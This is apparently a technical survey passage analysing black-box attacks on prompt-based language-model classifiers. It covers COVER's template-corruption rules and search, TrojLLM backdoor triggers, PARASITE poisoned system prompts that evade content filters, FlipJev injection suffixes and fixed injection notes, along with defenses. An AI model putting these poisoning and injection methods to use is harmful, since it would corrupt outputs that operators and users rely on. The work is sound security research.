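A large conversational model can assess its own certainty, which offers another substitute for the missing probabilities. *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs* (Chen, Tang and Chen, 2025) uses the variation in this assessment between prompt templates to guide its search. The masked-word models that COVER attacks cannot give such an assessment.

### Ten ways to damage a template

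The first six rules edit characters and the other four edit words.

| Rule | Change | Result for "The sentiment is [MASK]" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert a space into a word | The sen timent is [MASK] |
| 2 | Insert a punctuation mark into a word | The sent*iment is [MASK] |
| 3 | Swap two neighboring characters | The senitment is [MASK] |
| 4 | Delete a character | The seniment is [MASK] |
| 5 | Replace a character | The 5entiment is [MASK] |
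| 6 | Double a character | The senttiment is [MASK] |
| 7 | Move the gap | The [MASK] sentiment is |
| 8 | Swap two words, leaving the gap in place | The is sentiment [MASK] |
| 9 | Add a negative word after the verb | The sentiment is little [MASK] |
| 10 | Add a word before and after the template | sad The sentiment is [MASK] sad |

Rules 1 to 5 and rule 10 come from ROCKET, an attack on input texts that Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) described in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*. Tan and colleagues added the other four.

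The character edits work by changing how the tokenizer splits a word. A common word such as "sentiment" usually has its own vocabulary entry, with an embedding that the model has processed many times. The tokenizer has to break "5entiment" into fragments, so the model receives several unfamiliar embeddings instead of the one that appeared in every tuning example.

Rules 7 and 8 keep all the words but change their order. Moving the gap is probably the more harmful of the two, because the model learned during tuning to produce "great" or "terrible" in one place, and the words next to the gap affect its prediction most directly.

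Rules 9 and 10 add words that carry their own meaning, and it is debatable whether "little" leaves the right answer unchanged. These rules also require COVER's attacker to guess, from knowing English and the task, that "little" and "sad" will push the model's prediction away from "great".

### The search, step by step

COVER takes one correctly classified text at a time. It records every altered template that has produced a wrong label and how many times each has done so, and it uses this record for all later texts.

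1. If the record contains anything, COVER tries the two templates with the most successes. When one changes the label, COVER adds one to its count and moves on to the next text.
2. If both fail, or the record is empty, COVER applies rule 10 and then rule 9 to the clean template and tries the result. For the film reviews this gives "sad The sentiment is little [MASK] sad".
3. If that fails too, COVER picks one of rules 1 to 9 at random, applies it to the template from step 2 and tries again. It keeps adding random damage to the same template until the label changes or it reaches its limit, which Tan and colleagues set at 30 iterations per text.

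The next table shows two reviews at each of these steps, with invented labels. The first review, "Slow to start, but I left the cinema smiling", is favorable, and the second, "Two hours I will never get back", is unfavorable.

| Review | Query | Template | Source | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | sad The sentiment is little [MASK] sad | Step 2 | Positive |
| First | 2 | sad The senitment is little [MASK] sad | Rule 3 | Positive |
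| First | 3 | sad The [MASK] senitment is little sad | Rule 7 | Negative, so the attack succeeds |
| Second | 1 | sad The [MASK] senitment is little sad | Record | Negative |
| Second | 2 | sad The sentiment is little [MASK] sad | Step 2 | Negative |
| Second | 3 | sad is sentiment The little [MASK] sad | Rule 8 | Negative |
| Second | 4 | sad is sentimet The little [MASK] sad | Rule 4 | Positive, so the attack succeeds |

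The misspelling in the first review's second query did not change the predicted label, but COVER keeps it. Without probabilities, COVER cannot measure whether an edit helped, so it never undoes one. After many failed attempts in a row, the template is reduced to fragments.

The template that worked on the first review failed on the second because it pushed the model toward "negative", which was already the right answer. After two reviews, the record holds one template that pushes toward each label. The attack may then need one query for a later favorable review and two for an unfavorable one.

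This suggests why two stored templates can be enough. Suppose one makes the classifier predict "negative" for every text and the other makes it predict "positive". For any text, one of the two predictions is then wrong. The same would hold with fourteen classes, because any wrong class counts as a success and two different fixed predictions cannot both be right. Tan and colleagues don't report which labels their stored templates favored, so this explanation is an inference from the algorithm. It fits their finding that success rates and query counts stayed fairly stable when they raised the number of stored templates tried from 2 to 64.

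Tan and colleagues call the search greedy. In most text attacks, that means taking the edit that most lowers the right class's probability, but here it means first trying the templates that have succeeded most often. In the algorithm as printed, a template outside the top two is not tried again, so its success count cannot grow unless the random search happens to produce the same string. The first templates to succeed therefore tend to keep their places, even if a later one would work on more texts. The exception is the template from step 2, which COVER tries whenever the stored ones fail. If that template is also one of the stored ones, this wastes a query on a template that has just failed.

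### The experiments

Tan and colleagues attacked BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, each tuned with 8 shots for ten epochs. They used two pairs of manual templates for each data set.

All eight data sets have two classes. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews. For Amazon-LB, the classifier must tell verified reviews of luxury beauty products from unverified ones, and for CGFake it must tell human reviews from computer-generated ones. HSOL contains tweets, some of them hateful or offensive, and Jigsaw2018 contains Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic. Enron and SpamAssassin contain email, some of it spam.

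The first baseline, rocket-prompt, applies ROCKET's method to the template. ROCKET normally skips words such as "the" and "is", but Tan and colleagues had it edit them as well, since a short template may contain little else. The second baseline, COVE, is COVER without the greedy strategy, so it uses the ten rules but does not reuse successful templates.

In the next table, the first figure in each pair is COVE's success rate and the second is COVER's. Accuracy is the classifiers' average before any attack.

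| Data set | Accuracy (%) | BERT-base (%) | RoBERTa-base (%) | RoBERTa-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 83.0 | 99.8 → 100 | 97.5 → 99.9 | 97.3 → 99.8 |
| IMDB | 79.2 | 72.8 → 94.9 | 64.6 → 92.3 | 79.1 → 96.1 |
| Amazon-LB | 71.8 | 100 → 100 | 90.2 → 98.0 | 93.5 → 95.8 |
| CGFake | 62.5 | 100 → 100 | 97.4 → 98.5 | 91.1 → 91.8 |
| HSOL | 70.5 | 57.2 → 89.9 | 35.3 → 87.5 | 13.2 → 27.7 |
| Jigsaw2018 | 74.2 | 46.2 → 86.4 | 37.6 → 77.2 | 22.2 → 31.7 |
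| Enron | 76.6 | 85.8 → 96.7 | 97.2 → 99.4 | 90.9 → 93.8 |
| SpamAssassin | 81.8 | 92.3 → 99.8 | 99.8 → 100 | 96.2 → 97.4 |

COVER changed more than 90% of the correct predictions in 18 of the 24 cases. The other six cases all involved hateful or toxic text. On RoBERTa-large, the attack failed on more than two thirds of those texts.

Some of the high figures are weak evidence. The CGFake classifiers were right only 62.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so many of their correct answers were probably only narrowly correct, and almost any disturbance could reverse them. The results for SST-2 and SpamAssassin are stronger evidence because those classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

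Averaging over the eight data sets gives a simpler comparison of the three methods.

| Model | rocket-prompt | COVE | COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success rate (%)** | | | |
| BERT-base | 60.8 | 81.8 | 96.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.6 | 77.5 | 94.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 65.4 | 72.9 | 79.3 |
| **Queries** | | | |
| BERT-base | 7,003 | 3,507 | 1,215 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6,433 | 4,119 | 1,715 |
| RoBERTa-large | 7,631 | 5,647 | 4,330 |

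In their text, Tan and colleagues give COVER's average for RoBERTa-large as 75.3%, but their results average 79.3%. The 75.3% is most likely a misprint, since their averages for the other two models are correct. Their claim that COVER significantly outperforms both baselines is true of the averages, but on CGFake with RoBERTa-large, rocket-prompt reached 95.2% and COVER 91.8%.

### What the record of successes adds

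Reusing templates saves queries. On BERT-base, COVER needed about a third as many as COVE. Reuse also raises the success rate by a surprising amount. On HSOL with RoBERTa-base, COVER changed 87.5% of the labels, compared with 35.3% for COVE.

A gain of that size is possible only if harmful templates carry over from text to text. COVE starts afresh on each tweet and usually runs out of tries before it finds a template that works. COVER needs to find one only occasionally, because it can reuse the templates in its record on many other tweets.

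Tan and colleagues describe COVE only as the heuristic rules without the greedy strategy, so it is unclear whether COVE keeps the fixed start in step 2. If it doesn't, some of COVER's lead over COVE comes from starting with "sad" and "little" rather than from memory.

If two stored templates account for most of the successful attacks, an attacker might stop searching after the first few dozen texts and just choose between those two for each new text. The attacker would still need to know the text's true class or see the label after the first try. A single frozen template would probably do worse. If it made the classifier give the same answer every time, it would change about half the correct predictions on a balanced data set. Tan and colleagues don't report how well their best template works alone, which would be the most useful figure for an operator worried about one lasting change.

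### Why RoBERTa-large resists on toxic text

The classifiers for HSOL and Jigsaw2018 were less accurate than those for SST-2, so greater accuracy doesn't explain the failures. One clue is that the results were reversed when Chen and colleagues used the original ROCKET to edit the texts rather than the template.

| Data set | ROCKET, editing the text (%) | rocket-prompt, editing the template (%) |
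|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 72.4 | 3.7 to 22.6 |
| SpamAssassin | 1.1 | 74.5 to 99.7 |

The victims in the first column were right 95.7% and 99.3% of the time before the attack, far more often than the few-shot classifiers, so only the reversal between the rows is of interest. A likely reason for the reversal is that one or two words often make a tweet offensive, while an email contains many signs of spam. An attacker who can edit the tweet can break up the offensive words, but one who edits the template leaves them intact. A few misspellings in an email hide almost none of the signs of spam, whereas a damaged template affects the gap where the model gives its answer.

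The choice of template matters too. Tan and colleagues also attacked RoBERTa-large with templates of three lengths, two of each length, with the parts of one in the opposite order to the other. The table gives COVER's success rate, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Template length | SST-2 | Amazon-LB | HSOL | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 99.8% (618) | 90.9% (3,901) | 55.7% (6,528) | 92.4% (3,422) |
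| 6 to 8 | 100% (643) | 99.0% (1,565) | 36.8% (9,717) | 98.2% (981) |
| 11 to 13 | 99.7% (1,191) | 99.6% (727) | 93.8% (1,657) | 60.0% (6,655) |

They conclude that template length does not significantly affect the attack. The average success rates support this, since they lie between 83% and 89% for all three lengths, but the results on individual data sets do not. Between the middle group and the longest, the success rate rose from 36.8% to 93.8% on HSOL and fell from 98.2% to 60% on Enron. With only two templates in each group, these swings may come from the particular wording rather than length. Either way, RoBERTa-large's resistance on hateful tweets depends on the template, since the attack nearly always succeeded with other templates around the same kind of text.

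### What the query counts measure

The query counts that Tan and colleagues report cannot be for single texts, although their definition, the number of queries to the model after crafting a victim input, suggests that they are. The largest count is 14,560, for rocket-prompt on HSOL with RoBERTa-large, but the limit was 30 iterations per text. ROCKET itself needed an average of 18.5 queries per text on HSOL.

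The query counts make sense as totals for a whole test. In that largest case, only 3.7% of the attacks succeeded, so almost every text must have used all 30 of its tries, and 14,560 divided by 30 is about 485 texts. The lowest counts suggest a similar number. COVER changed every label on SST-2 with BERT-base in 494 queries, and each text needs at least one query, so the test had at most 494 texts.

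If each test had about 490 texts, COVER needed about 1.5 queries per review on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large. On HSOL, it needed about 22 per tweet, counting failed attempts, or nearly 80 per success. An operator who blocked an account after fifty similar requests would barely affect an attack on a few dozen film reviews but would stop most attempts on tweets.

The true number of queries may be higher than reported, because it is unclear which queries count. In the printed algorithm, the counter for stored templates goes up only when one of them succeeds. A text that is classified correctly with the first stored template but misclassified with the second would then add one query to the total instead of two. This could explain how COVER changed every label on SST-2 with about one counted query per review, even though a template that always gives the same answer would be wrong for only the positive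 or only the negative reviews. Alternatively, a single altered template may have reversed nearly all the predictions, for instance because the model treated "little" as a negation. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

As printed, the random search in step 3 has the same flaw, with worse consequences. Its counter advances only after a success, when the search ends anyway. The other stopping condition checks the length of the text in the clean template, which never changes. The search would therefore run forever on the first text it could not attack successfully. But the experiments finished, and the failures seem to have used about 30 queries each, so the program that Tan and colleagues ran must have counted failed tries in this loop. The error is probably only in the printed version.

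One entry also looks like a copying mistake. COVE's query count on HSOL is 6,638.8 for both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, though its success rates were 57.2% and 35.3%. With about 490 texts, the failures on RoBERTa-base alone should have taken more than 9,000 queries. COVE's average of 4,119 on RoBERTa-base is therefore probably too low, and COVER probably saves somewhat more queries there than it appears to.

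None of this changes the ranking of the three methods, and COVER has the lowest count in all 24 cases, often by a wide margin. It does mean that these counts shouldn't be compared directly with the per-text budgets of other attacks.

### COVER-N and the journal extension

The 2025 extension, *Exploring the vulnerability of black-box adversarial attack on prompt-based learning*, adds a variant, COVER-N, which combines the greedy search with further use of negative words. It compares COVER and COVER-N with ROCKET and COVE on the same eight data sets, again averaging results over four templates for each. It reports an average success rate close to 90% and an average of around 3,000 queries.

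Those figures are almost the same as those of the original COVER attack, which averaged 89.8% with about 2,420 queries across all 24 cases in the conference paper. The overall result therefore provides no evidence that extra negative words strengthen the attack. They could still help on particular data sets, though there was little room for improvement outside the two toxicity data sets.

The extension also reports that the method remains effective when the number of tuning examples, the template length and the number of permitted queries vary. The original attack's results on these points were more mixed. Besides the swings between templates, Tan and colleagues found that COVER's success rate tended to fall as the victim received more labelled examples, and they suggest extra training data as a partial defense. AToP's triggers also became less effective against classifiers tuned on more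 examples.

Sentiment classifiers were the exception, since more examples did not protect them. Tan and colleagues suspect that the reviews are too short to make the model robust. That may be true of SST-2, where many texts are a single phrase, but IMDB reviews are often several paragraphs long. Alternatively, the attack may still work because words such as "sad" and "little" bear directly on sentiment, so a model that has learned the task better also responds to them more strongly. An attack limited to the six character rules would help distinguish the two explanations.

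When Tan and colleagues capped the number of queries, COVER generally kept its lead over the two baselines. But on the fake and unverified reviews, all three methods performed about equally well. The classifiers were at or near their weakest on those tasks, and random damage was often enough to change their answers. The record of past successes is useful mainly when harmful templates are hard to find but work on many texts once found.

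## Black-box searches guided by a score

An attacker who sees probabilities can rank altered templates before any of them changes the label, which COVER cannot do.

An attacker needs some way to rank templates because nobody can test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and five positions to fill, there are 50,000⁵ templates, or about 3 × 10²³. Jev, the hosted decision model, answered about 65,000 queries an hour when Liu and colleagues attacked it with FlipJev. At that rate, testing every template would take about 550 trillion years. Choosing the best word for one position at a time would take only 250,000 queries, or about four hours, but would miss words that do harm only in combination. TrojLLM, PARASITE and FlipJev all use a numerical score to decide which combinations to try.

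### Turning probabilities into a reward

TrojLLM (2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a high reward. The method comes from *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to search for helpful prompts. A small language model, distilGPT-2, writes a prompt one token at a time. The attacker sends the prompt to the victim with some labelled texts, converts the victim's outputs into a reward, and adjusts the small model so that tokens from high-scoring prompts become more likely. These adjustments use gradients only from the attacker's own small model.

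The reward depends on the margin between the class c that the attacker wants and its strongest rival:

margin(c) = P(c) − max P(c′), taken over all other classes c′

The margin is positive exactly when the victim chooses c. Suppose an attacker wants news reports classified as sport. Trigger A gives sport a probability of 0.40 and business 0.55. Trigger B gives sport only 0.30, but no other topic gets more than 0.28. Ranking by the probability of sport would favor trigger A, although only trigger B gets the text classified as sport. The margins, −0.15 and +0.02, rank them correctly. With two classes, the margin is 2P(c) − 1, so both scores rank candidates the same way.

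Xue and colleagues multiply negative margins by 180 and positive ones by 200. The classifier rates the favorable film review 0.75 positive and 0.25 negative. For an attacker who wants "negative", the margin is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so the reward is 180 × (−0.5) = −90. If a trigger raises the negative class to 0.40, the margin becomes −0.2 and the reward rises to −36, even though the label is still "positive".

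Deng and colleagues chose this kind of reward because a search that only maximizes the right class's probability may settle on a prompt that gives the same class for every text. They intended the larger factor to favor correct predictions, but with factors of 180 and 200 it can instead favor a prompt that always gives the same class. On a balanced set of reviews, a prompt that always answers "positive" with probability 0.99 gets an average reward of (200 × 0.98 − 180 × 0.98) / 2 = 9.8. A prompt that classifies every review correctly with probability 0.52 gets only 200 × 0.04 = 8. Deng and colleagues also rescale the rewards for each text, which weakens this preference, and in practice both groups found accurate prompts. Someone searching for a trigger, however, wants a string that produces the same class for every text.

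### Why TrojLLM finds the prompt before the trigger

TrojLLM's attacker wants a prompt that classifies ordinary texts well and a trigger that forces a chosen class. Xue and colleagues compared several ways of searching for both, using 16 labelled examples per class for the search and another 16 per class for validation. These are their results on RoBERTa-large.

| Search | Film reviews: accuracy (%) | Film reviews: success (%) | News: accuracy (%) | News: success (%) |
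|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and trigger together | 76.1 | 52.9 | 58.3 | 27.4 |
| Prompt only, with a fixed rare trigger | 47.3 | 98.1 | 26.1 | 93.9 |
| Prompt, then trigger | 91.9 | 93.7 | 80.4 | 94.2 |
| Prompt, then trigger, then extra prompt tokens | 93.7 | 96.7 | 82.9 | 98.6 |

Searching for the prompt and trigger together produced a mediocre prompt and a trigger that barely worked. If texts already in the target class count as successes, a useless trigger would score about 50% on the reviews and 25% on the four news topics. Searching for the prompt alone produced high success rates, but accuracy fell to chance. A prompt that put every text in the target class would give similar figures, so this search probably found no backdoor.

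Searching separately avoids this conflict because, once the prompt is fixed, the choice of trigger can't affect accuracy on texts without the trigger. Xue and colleagues then strengthen the trigger by adding new tokens to the prompt and keeping the existing ones, since changing even one existing token could spoil both the prompt and the trigger.

The extra tokens raised success by only about four percentage points on average, over five data sets and two models. They mattered more when the trigger was short. In news classification, a two-token trigger succeeded 70.3% of the time with the clean prompt and 94.4% with two extra prompt tokens. A three-token trigger reached 94.2% with the clean prompt, so adding two tokens to the prompt had about the same effect here as adding one to the trigger.

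The trigger results look stronger than they are for two reasons. Xue and colleagues found their triggers using prompts they had built themselves, so the results don't show how well a trigger would work with an operator's own prompt. Also, several of the one-word triggers for film reviews are words of praise. The one for RoBERTa-large is the verbalizer's word for the positive class, and adding it may change the review's sentiment as well as mislead the classifier.

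Xue and colleagues propose a defense based on removing tokens from a suspect prompt. Removing a token should greatly reduce a clean prompt's accuracy but have little effect on a poisoned prompt's, because the last tokens of a poisoned prompt were added to one that already worked. The operator would then trim a poisoned prompt until its accuracy dropped sharply. They report no test of this defense, and their results suggest that it would achieve little, because trimming the added tokens restores the clean prompt, with which the trigger already succeeded in 93.7% of cases on film reviews. The defense could also flag harmless prompts, since a long handwritten instruction often remains accurate without one of its words.

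### PARASITE: a system prompt that spoils one answer

PARASITE's poisoned system prompt is meant to make the model answer one chosen question incorrectly, however a user phrases it. Unlike TrojLLM, it needs no separate trigger, because the question itself causes the wrong answer.

In the first stage, GPT-4o-mini drafts a prompt, receives a summary of the prompt's failures and writes a new version. Three rounds of this cost about a third of a cent. The score is the share of ordinary questions the victim model answers correctly, minus the share of target questions on which the attack fails.

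PARASITE's second stage refines the best draft. The attack deletes each word in turn to measure how much it matters, then works through the words from most to least important. For each word, it tries splitting it, swapping neighboring characters, replacing a character with one from a nearby key, deleting a character or using a synonym. The first four resemble COVER's character rules. But PARASITE measures each change and keeps it only if it improves the combined result on target and ordinary questions, whereas COVER lets its edits accumulate. This testing accounts for nearly all of the attack's cost of about $2 per target question.

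Pham and Le tested the prompts on trivia questions and scored each answer with F1, which measures its word overlap with the correct answer. A successful attack has a low score on the target question and a high score on the others. The test questions were new phrasings of each target and 1,000 ordinary questions that the search had not used.

| Model | Ordinary questions, handwritten prompt | Ordinary questions, poisoned prompt | Target question, handwritten prompt | Target question, poisoned prompt |
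|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 85.0 | 66.8 | 96.5 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 64.3 | 45.2 | 99.8 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 52.1 | 44.0 | 100.0 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 50.3 | 95.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2 | 71.4 | 99.3 | 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.2 | 61.0 | 99.6 | 69.5 |

The attack worked as intended on GPT-4o-mini, although Pham and Le tried only ten target questions on each of the two OpenAI models. On Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1, the poisoned prompt lowered scores on ordinary questions by 18 to 19 points, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's "minimal degradation". Qwen2.5-7B scored about 20 points lower with the poisoned prompt than with no system prompt. Using more ordinary questions in the search did not recover the loss. Someone who compared a downloaded prompt with a simple one of their own would probably notice a drop of that size.

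In the test closest to classification, the model chooses between two answers, one of which is the attacker's. With the poisoned prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave the attacker's answer to 73.0% of target questions and answered 62.8% of ordinary ones correctly. The figures for DeepSeek were 58.9% and 55.3%. Random guessing would score 50% on both measures, so the DeepSeek result is weak evidence of control.

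Pham and Le also tested whether filters would catch the poisoned prompts. GPT-5, acting as a judge, detected about 81% of the prompts from an older attack that produces gibberish. GPT-5, a grammar check, Llama Guard and Microsoft's content filter each caught fewer than 7% of PARASITE's prompts. Pham and Le say that perplexity filters fail too, but in the main paper they give no detection rate, only the argument that the prompts share few words with the target question. That would defeat a similarity check but has little to do with perplexity.

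A strict spelling filter would reject many legitimate prompts, since Pham and Le found spelling and grammar mistakes in the published system prompts of real AI tools. An operator could correct the mistakes instead, but when GPT-4o-mini did this, DeepSeek's rate on the two-answer test fell only from 58.9% to 55.8%. A full paraphrase left Qwen2.5-7B's rate at 64.3%. The harm therefore seems to come largely from what the prompt says rather than its misspellings.

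Another experiment by Pham and Le appears to show the opposite. Without typing errors in the second stage, results on Qwen2.5-7B fell to about 23% on both target and ordinary questions. They conclude that the search needs typing errors to make fine adjustments. But the first stage had produced a prompt that scored 36.3% on target questions and 66.2% on ordinary ones, and the second stage keeps only changes that improve the result on its training questions. It should not normally end so far below its starting point, so something other than the missing typing errors may have caused the drop.

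### FlipJev: thousands of cheap guesses

PARASITE and TrojLLM use a language model to write candidates. Liu and colleagues argue that this wastes time against a model such as Jev, which answers in about 0.3 seconds, because the attacker's model becomes the slowest part of the search. FlipJev instead makes its candidates with random word edits and uses its whole budget for queries. Each candidate is a suffix of at most 32 tokens, added to the content and not to the developer's question.

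The search imitates evolution:

1. Start from a short seed text and measure the probability that Jev gives to the wrong answer.
2. Make 64 new suffixes by replacing, inserting, deleting, swapping or copying words, adding random characters, or combining two earlier suffixes.
3. Query Jev with each and keep the best 16 overall. A suffix that flips the answer ranks above any that doesn't, and otherwise a higher wrong-answer probability wins, with a small penalty for length.
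4. Repeat, with more edits per suffix if ten rounds pass without progress.
5. When a suffix flips the answer, confirm it with repeated queries and remove any words it doesn't need.

The edits draw on a list of about 110 words, which excludes words that name the question's subject, such as "team" and "league" for a question about sport. Such a list can form about 2 × 10¹⁶ eight-word sequences, but a budget of 2,000 queries allows only about 31 rounds of 64 suffixes.

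Liu and colleagues tested fixed injections, which were written before the attack and never adapted to Jev's responses. The strategies included direct requests for the wrong answer, orders to ignore earlier instructions, false corrections and forged model outputs. None changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests on a task about the content of emails. Five of the strategies also failed on all 264 test documents from nine other data sets, which included news, patents and court decisions.

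The adaptive search flipped Jev's classification of 58 of 180 documents (32%) from the same nine data sets. Jev had classified all of these documents correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. On fresh queries, 50 of the 58 flips recurred at least six times out of ten. The success rate ranged from 5% on DBpedia to 65% on short questions, and it was still rising when the searches reached their limit of 2,000 queries.

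To find a universal suffix, FlipJev averages the wrong-answer probability over ten training documents. One suffix per data set flipped 114 of the 264 test documents, or 43%, while a neutral note flipped none. On DBpedia, the universal suffix flipped 63%, compared with 5% for suffixes made for individual documents. This comparison favors the universal search because it could use up to 50,000 queries instead of 2,000. The nine universal searches cost $27 in total.

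Some suffixes also worked on other tasks. One that Liu and colleagues found on full scientific papers flipped 90% to 100% of documents in five other data sets, each with its own question. That suffix was exceptional, as the average flip rate over all 72 combinations of suffix and new data set was 18%.

The suffixes don't seem to work as instructions. In a repeat test, the original suffixes flipped 46% of documents, but shuffling their words reduced this to zero, and replacing the word for the wrong answer with its opposite reduced it to 3%. Adding a warning to the developer's question not to follow instructions in the content raised Jev's rate to 59%. On five data sets, the same suffixes had no effect when the developer offered a choice between named options instead of asking whether a statement was true. But suffixes from a new search against the choice format flipped 22 of 60 documents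 on two of those data sets.

### When a fixed text is enough

A search is unnecessary if a fixed text already works. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five hosted classifiers on news topics: three general language models and two typed decision models, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev. One fixed note said that editors had verified the attacker's topic, and another version added that the label was certain. The researchers also used probabilities to search 840 combinations of handwritten parts for the text that worked best on 20 articles, then tested that text on other articles.

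The table gives the share of articles that moved to the attacker's topic, leaving out those already assigned to it. The search results come from a different set of articles, so small differences mean little.

| System | Fixed note (%) | Note claiming certainty (%) | Text found by search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 65 | 100 | 98 or more |
| Kimi-K3 | 31 | 100 | 98 or more |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30 | 100 | 98 or more |
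| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1 | 75 | 95 |
| Jev 1.14 | 10 | 16 | 78 |

On the general models, an attacker with no knowledge of the probabilities could match the search by adding one sentence. On Qwen3.8-Flash, the search's best result was the note claiming certainty. Feedback made a large difference only on Jev, the most resistant system.

Jev's 10% also shows that FlipJev's zero for fixed injections does not hold everywhere. Liu and colleagues used an earlier version of Jev, asked yes-or-no questions and counted only decisions that were initially correct. Yao and colleagues asked Jev to choose among four topics and included articles it had already misclassified. Its answers on some of those were probably easier to change.

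An operator can also use these probabilities to look for attacks, by sending low-confidence answers to a person, but this check missed many attacks when Yao and colleagues tested it. They set the threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary articles. On the three general models, the check missed 36% to 54% of successful attacks with the fixed note and 95% to 100% of those with the note claiming certainty. Changing the operator's prompt worked better. Putting markers around the article and stating in a system message that everything between them was data reduced the success rate of the note claiming certainty to between 1% and 3%. On gpt-6-luna, 33% of attacks still succeeded when the same rules were placed after the question.

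### Searching between the words

An attacker can also use scores to search the continuous space of embeddings, where small changes are possible. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that proposes an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each position in the prompt, replaces it with the nearest real token, and queries the victim with the resulting text. Small changes to an embedding often lead back to the same token, so the query provides no new information. The embeddings can come from a different model, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights. Maus and colleagues tried a simple random search and Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next query. For image generation, they allowed 5,000 to 10,000 prompts per search. They tested the method on image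 and text generation, so its value against classifiers remains unknown.

### Would hiding the probabilities help?

If probabilities help attackers, an operator could withhold them and return only labels. Xue and colleagues measured how this affects TrojLLM by running the attack on film reviews with and without probabilities.

| Victim | Success with probabilities (%) | Success with labels only (%) |
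|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 96.7 | 94.6 |
| Llama 2 | 90.0 | 88.2 |
| GPT-J | 93.2 | 92.1 |
| GPT-3 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Average | 94.9 | 93.7 |

TrojLLM looks for one trigger that works on many texts, so when the probabilities are hidden, it can count flipped labels instead. This score is coarser but still usable. Hiding the probabilities lowered average success by 1.2 points, though on GPT-3 the label-only attack did slightly better.

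This comparison probably understates the value of probabilities. It covers only one two-class task, where a word of praise can serve as the trigger. It also includes no query counts, so the label-only search may have needed many more queries, as it did in the image attacks of Ilyas and colleagues.

Hiding the probabilities should matter more in an attack on a single text, because there is no batch over which to count flips. Liu and colleagues compared three searches on each of three long emails, with 1,500 queries per search. Random edits that ignored Jev's responses never raised the wrong answer's probability above 0.07. The evolutionary search flipped Jev's answer on one email and raised the wrong answer's probability to 0.48 on the other two. A simpler search that improved one suffix at a time flipped the answer on the same email but reached only about 0.25 on the others. Until the first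 flip, an attacker who sees only labels has no more guidance than the random search had. However, the random search was unusually weak because it returned to the seed text before every attempt. A COVER-style search, which accumulates its edits, might have raised the probability further.

Label-only attackers may also have to alter the text more. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs (2025)*, a label-only attack succeeded in up to 52.87% of cases with 50 queries, but its altered texts were less similar to the originals than those from attacks that used probabilities or gradients. This would matter much less to a template attacker, who doesn't have to preserve the wording.

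Rounding the probabilities is not enough, since Jev already rounded them to two decimals when FlipJev attacked it. An operator could instead distort them without changing the label. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) does this for image classifiers by dividing the range of margins into short intervals. Within an interval, a decrease in the true margin sometimes lowers the reported margin and sometimes raises it, so the attacker can't tell whether a small change helped. An earlier defense used a smooth curve, and Fu and colleagues reduced its accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% by switching the search direction whenever progress stopped.

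The dashed version may protect text classifiers less well. The reported margin stays in the same interval as the true one, so the attacker can still see any change large enough to reach another interval. Changes to pixels can be tiny, but replacing one word may move the margin across several intervals. Wider intervals would hide more of these jumps but would also make the probabilities less useful to honest users. Because the defense leaves the labels unchanged, it has no effect on COVER or on the label-only version of TrojLLM.

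## What counts as a successful template attack

Tan and colleagues report that COVER changes 99.8% of RoBERTa-large's correct predictions on SST-2 film reviews. PromptAttack lowers the same model's accuracy on SST-2 to 33%. These results aren't directly comparable, because COVER can use a different altered template for each review, while PromptAttack applies the same one to all of them.

### One template for all texts, or one for each

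A drop in accuracy gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. Shi and colleagues report that PromptAttack's template lowered accuracy from 89.79% to 33.02%. Some of the reviews classified correctly under attack may have been misclassified before it, but these can make up at most 10.21% of all reviews. The template's success rate is therefore between 63% and 75% by the definition used for COVER.

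AToP falls between the two, because Xu and colleagues count a text as misclassified if any of three triggers works. Their best average of 49.9% could mean that each trigger succeeds on about 17% of texts, if no two work on the same text, or on as many as 49.9%, if all three work on the same texts. They also gave the random words three tries, so that comparison is fair.

An attack can reach a high success rate through many tries, even if each try rarely works. Suppose each altered template has a 10% chance of flipping a correct prediction, independently of the others. With 30 tries per text, which is COVER's limit, the attacker would flip 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, of the correct predictions. COVER's edits accumulate, so its tries aren't independent, and the real figure could be higher or lower.

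### When two constant answers are enough

A classifier might label 900 of 1,000 film reviews correctly, 450 of the 500 positive ones and 450 of the 500 negative ones. Two altered templates could each make it give every review the same answer, "negative" with one and "positive" with the other.

| Attack | Correct predictions changed | Success rate (%) | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Negative" template on every review | 450 of 900 | 50 | 50 |
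| "Positive" template on every review | 450 of 900 | 50 | 50 |
| Whichever template works on each review | 900 of 900 | 100 | 0 |

The attacker in the last row needs at most two queries per review. If they always try the "negative" template first, they need one query for a positive review and two for a negative one, an average of 1.5. An attacker who knows the true classes, like the one in COVER, needs no queries at all once they have the two templates.

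COVER tries its two most successful stored templates first, which could explain its high success rates, but its query counts don't show whether it does.

PromptAttack must use the same template for every input. A template that made the classifier always give the same answer would leave accuracy at 50%, which is close to most of PromptAttack's results. To push accuracy clearly below 50%, a template has to make the classifier wrong more often than right, so the 33% accuracy from beam search is a stronger result than it seems next to COVER's 99.8%.

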